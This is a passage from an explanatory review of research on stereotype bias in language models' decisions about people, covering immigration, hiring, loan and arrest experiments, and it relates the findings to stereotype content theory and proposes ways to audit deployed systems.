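Choices between otherwise identical candidates also show the direction of a preference better than its strength, because even a slight preference can decide the outcome every time. Employers rarely face identical applicants, so to find out how much a stereotype matters in practice, researchers have to compare candidates whose qualifications differ.

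### Candidates who differ

Mao and Zhao (2025), in *Digital Gatekeepers*, did this for immigration. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 10,000 pairs of invented applicants to the United States and asked which of the two to admit. The applicants differed at random in nine ways, including gender, country, education, job and plans for work. Mao and Zhao then estimated a weight, *β*, for each characteristic. If two applicants differ only in their country, the chance of choosing A over B is:

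probability = e^*β*A / (e^*β*A + e^*β*B)

India's weight was 0, so each other country's published weight gives the chance that a decision-maker would choose an applicant from that country over an otherwise identical Indian one. The human figures come from an earlier experiment by Hainmueller and Hopkins.

| Country | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 55% | 61% | 57% |
| Poland | 53% | 58% | 58% |
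| Mexico | 51% | 47% | 44% |
| Somalia | 43% | 46% | 53% |
| Sudan | 42% | 48% | 58% |
| Iraq | 35% | 48% | 59% |

Country and gender were among the least important of the nine characteristics. About 99% of the time, GPT-4 would choose an applicant with a job contract over one who still had to look for work. Mao and Zhao slightly overstate their finding when they write that most countries made no significant difference, because five of the nine comparisons with India were significant for GPT-4. But two of those five favoured Iraqis and Sudanese, whom people had rated lower.

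Mao and Zhao also interviewed the models. GPT-4 suggested that applicants from Iraq, Sudan and Somalia might need extra security checks, yet it chose applicants from these countries slightly more often than Indian applicants. This is direct evidence against assuming that an unfavourable association leads to unfavourable treatment.

Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People: Evidence from LLM Experiments*, tested 20 models for the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank. The models chose between two people based on documents such as loan applications or medical notes. Every pair of documents appeared twice, with the gender or ethnicity labels swapped the second time, so neither group had better documents overall.

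| Decision | Result |
|---|---|
| Favourable outcome, gender stated | Women chosen 56.4% of the time |
| Favourable outcome, names only | Women chosen 54.1% of the time |
| Unfavourable outcome, gender stated | Men chosen 51.3% of the time |
| Favourable outcome, by position in the prompt | First person chosen 57.2% of the time |

Ethnicity had even less effect. For favourable outcomes, the models chose White people very slightly less often than others, and the difference disappeared when Rozado removed the ethnicity label and left only names. For unfavourable outcomes, such as eviction or arrest, ethnicity made no significant difference. The order in which the two people appeared mattered more than either gender or ethnicity.

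Small preferences can still add up. If a company used these models for 10,000 such choices between a woman and a man, the models would choose the woman about 1,280 more times than the man.

The 70 decisions in which GPT-4 treated groups alike come from a test that Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2023. They found that Claude 2 tended to favour women and non-White people and to disfavour people over 60. *Discrimination by LLMs* (Huijzer and Chen, 2025) adapts the test into Dutch, with 151,200 prompts that vary a person's background, gender and age.

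#### Preferences for disadvantaged groups

Several of these preferences favour groups that face discrimination from people. The models Rozado tested favoured women, GPT-4 favoured Iraqi immigrants, and text-davinci-003 gave able-bodied and White people low priority for rescue. In Bai and colleagues' study, the models associated gay people with positive words and favoured gay candidates. This is unequal treatment and can be unfair to the person who loses out, but the argument that stereotypes lead to harm predicts the opposite.

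Rozado suggested that such preferences could come from the training text or from the people who help to train the models, but did not test either idea. Developers may also have trained models to avoid prejudice against the groups that tests usually cover. Kumar and colleagues found the most stereotyped answers in less-tested areas, such as caste and accents. If developers did train models this way, reassuring results about gender and ethnicity are weak evidence about how models treat homeless people, whom neither Rozado nor Mao and Zhao included.

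#### Which preferences could cause harm

A model can harmlessly prefer an older applicant for a place in a retirement home, but preferring a younger applicant for a loan may be illegal. In *Does It Lead to Prejudice or Discrimination?*, Aoshima and Akiyama (2026) therefore sort stereotypes by whether they are likely to lead to negative attitudes or harmful behaviour. They compared nine models on 70 two-option decisions with no objectively correct answer. They identified judgments that could have discriminatory results, in line with earlier research and current law. They also found stereotypes in situations that nobody had studied before.

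This approach infers stereotypes from decisions, whereas the BIAS map predicts behaviour from beliefs. Starting from decisions can reveal a harmful preference unrelated to warmth or competence. But "may lead to discrimination" is a forecast, and testing it would require following the decisions to see how they affect people.

Averages can hide some of the preferences that such a method is meant to find. *LLMにおける個人特性に基づくステレオタイプの定量的分析手法の提案* (2025), an earlier Japanese paper that also covers nine models and 70 questions, warns that standard statistical models may miss effects of age that do not follow a straight line. For example, if a model favoured 50-year-olds over both 20-year-olds and 80-year-olds, a straight line fitted to the results could be almost flat.

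### From a recommendation to an outcome

The harm from a biased recommendation depends on what people do with it. *Beyond the Binary Gender Bias in LLM Evaluated Insurance Claims* (2026) describes organisations that already use models to recommend decisions and influence how they allocate money. Rozado writes that several organisations use models to analyse résumés, and that some advertise the results as free of bias.

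A manager who reads every application may overrule the model, but one who sees only its shortlist cannot tell which applicants it left out. Bias is also hard to see in a single recommendation, just as it is in a single story.

Using a model to check for bias may not help much. When Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 review its own answers, it mostly missed the bias in them. Le Jeune and colleagues found that models rate several kinds of stereotype as slightly less harmful than people do.

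Changing to another company's model may not help either. In the regional study, the models ranked regions similarly in the job tasks, with an average correlation of .85 between models. If one employer's model passes over an applicant because of their region, the applicant would probably face the same preference elsewhere, even if every employer used a different model. When human managers have different prejudices, an applicant rejected by one still has a chance with another.

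Hiding group labels can reduce unequal treatment. Rozado recommends it and also recommends checking how each group fares overall. In that study, hiding the label removed the small ethnic difference but only part of the gender difference, because names still revealed gender. Hiding the label would also do little when a person's writing style or work history reveals their group.

Sometimes the user passes the stereotype on without any formal decision. In a study in *Nature* described by Stanford (2025), ChatGPT wrote résumés for hypothetical people and made the women younger and less experienced than the men. It also rated older men higher than others, even when the initial information was the same. A woman who asks for help with her résumé sees only her own version, so she can't tell that a man would have received a more impressive one.

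The experiments by Bai, Mao, Rozado and their colleagues measure only the model's answers, so they cannot show how often people act on them. An audit of a system in use could compare the model's recommendations with the final decisions and count how often staff overrule it for each group. To determine whether a stereotype was responsible for any differences between groups, the audit would also have to measure how warm and competent the model rates each group, and ideally which emotions it names.

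### Groups seen as cold and incompetent

The BIAS map predicts that people both attack and neglect groups such as homeless people and welfare recipients. A language model can attack members of these groups by writing abuse, marking them as security risks, or recommending their eviction or arrest. Neglect is easier, because a model that screens tenants or job applicants only has to rank these people low.

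There is more evidence of neglect than of attack. GPT-4o, as described earlier, declined to work with or live next door to someone with alcohol dependence. Text-davinci-003 assigned low trust to people labelled "Gypsy". This result depends on the label, but chatbot users will often use the same one. Safety News' *AI Chatbots play growing role from hiring to health care* describes a study in *Nature Health* which found that chatbots can subtly discriminate against people with illnesses such as schizophrenia, depression and AIDS. These conditions may attract pity as well as contempt.

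The clearest sign of behaviour resembling attack is that Mistral 7B tends to classify Palestinians and Muslims as a high security risk. If a company used such a model to direct guards, the people it flagged could face searches or worse. The newer models in Rozado's study chose almost evenly between ethnic groups when asked whom to arrest, evict or deport.

Researchers could use Rozado's method to test how models treat the groups for which the theory predicts contempt. For example, they could give the models the same tenancy files and swap the labels "currently homeless" and "currently renting". The result would be harder to interpret than one for ethnicity, because a landlord might argue that housing history is relevant. The arrest and school conflict scenarios would avoid that objection, since being homeless does not make anyone more likely to have started a fight.

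### Pitied groups

Elderly and disabled people are likely to receive help but also to be left out. The risk of exclusion is greatest where a model selects people for work, training or responsibility. Text-davinci-003's robot decisions both helped disabled people and left them out, and Bai and colleagues found that models made unfavourable decisions about older managers and disabled people.

The regional study suggests a milder pattern, in which the models tended to rate people from poorer regions as less competent but slightly warmer, and chose them less often for education, jobs and social contact. The higher warmth ratings apparently did not make up for the lower competence ratings, just as being seen as warm did not help the working mothers in Cuddy and colleagues' research.

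This kind of harm is easy to miss. If a test adds up favourable and unfavourable treatment, a model that always helps disabled people but never chooses them could score close to zero. A kind tone can also hide the harm. A chatbot might warmly encourage a blind student but suggest a less demanding course than it would suggest to a sighted student with the same grades. Testers would have to score the advice separately from the tone and compare the advice given to each student.

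### Envied groups

People tend to cooperate with groups they see as competent but cold, such as rich, Jewish and Asian people in US surveys. Ordinary screening might therefore show no harm to these groups, or even an advantage. The regional study fits this prediction, since the models chose the richer regions more often, although they rated them as slightly colder.

GPT-4's decisions about Asian and Jewish people fit the theory less well. It was more likely to recommend people with Asian names for clerical work and people with White names for supervisor positions. It also tended to invite Jewish friends to a religious service and Christian friends to a party. Neither is a clear case of cooperation with an envied group. This may be because people want more than competence from a manager or a party guest, so seeming cold counts against someone in these roles. The theory does not predict this,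 because it links association with competence alone.

Generated text is probably the more serious risk. The biographies in *From Myth to Model* portrayed Jewish characters as cleverer and less likable, a combination that Cuddy and colleagues consider dangerous when people look for someone to blame. A single biography does little damage, but a model can write millions, or help someone who already blames an envied group write something worse.

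Cuddy and colleagues expect attacks on envied groups mainly when a society is in trouble, whereas Bai, Rozado and the regional study all tested fairly ordinary decisions. A better test would have a model choose which of two shopkeepers to investigate for overcharging, with only their names or religions swapped between prompts. Half of the prompts would describe a normal year and half a severe food shortage. If the model chose a Jewish shopkeeper more often, but only in the shortage prompts, it would reproduce the pattern of blame that the theory describes.
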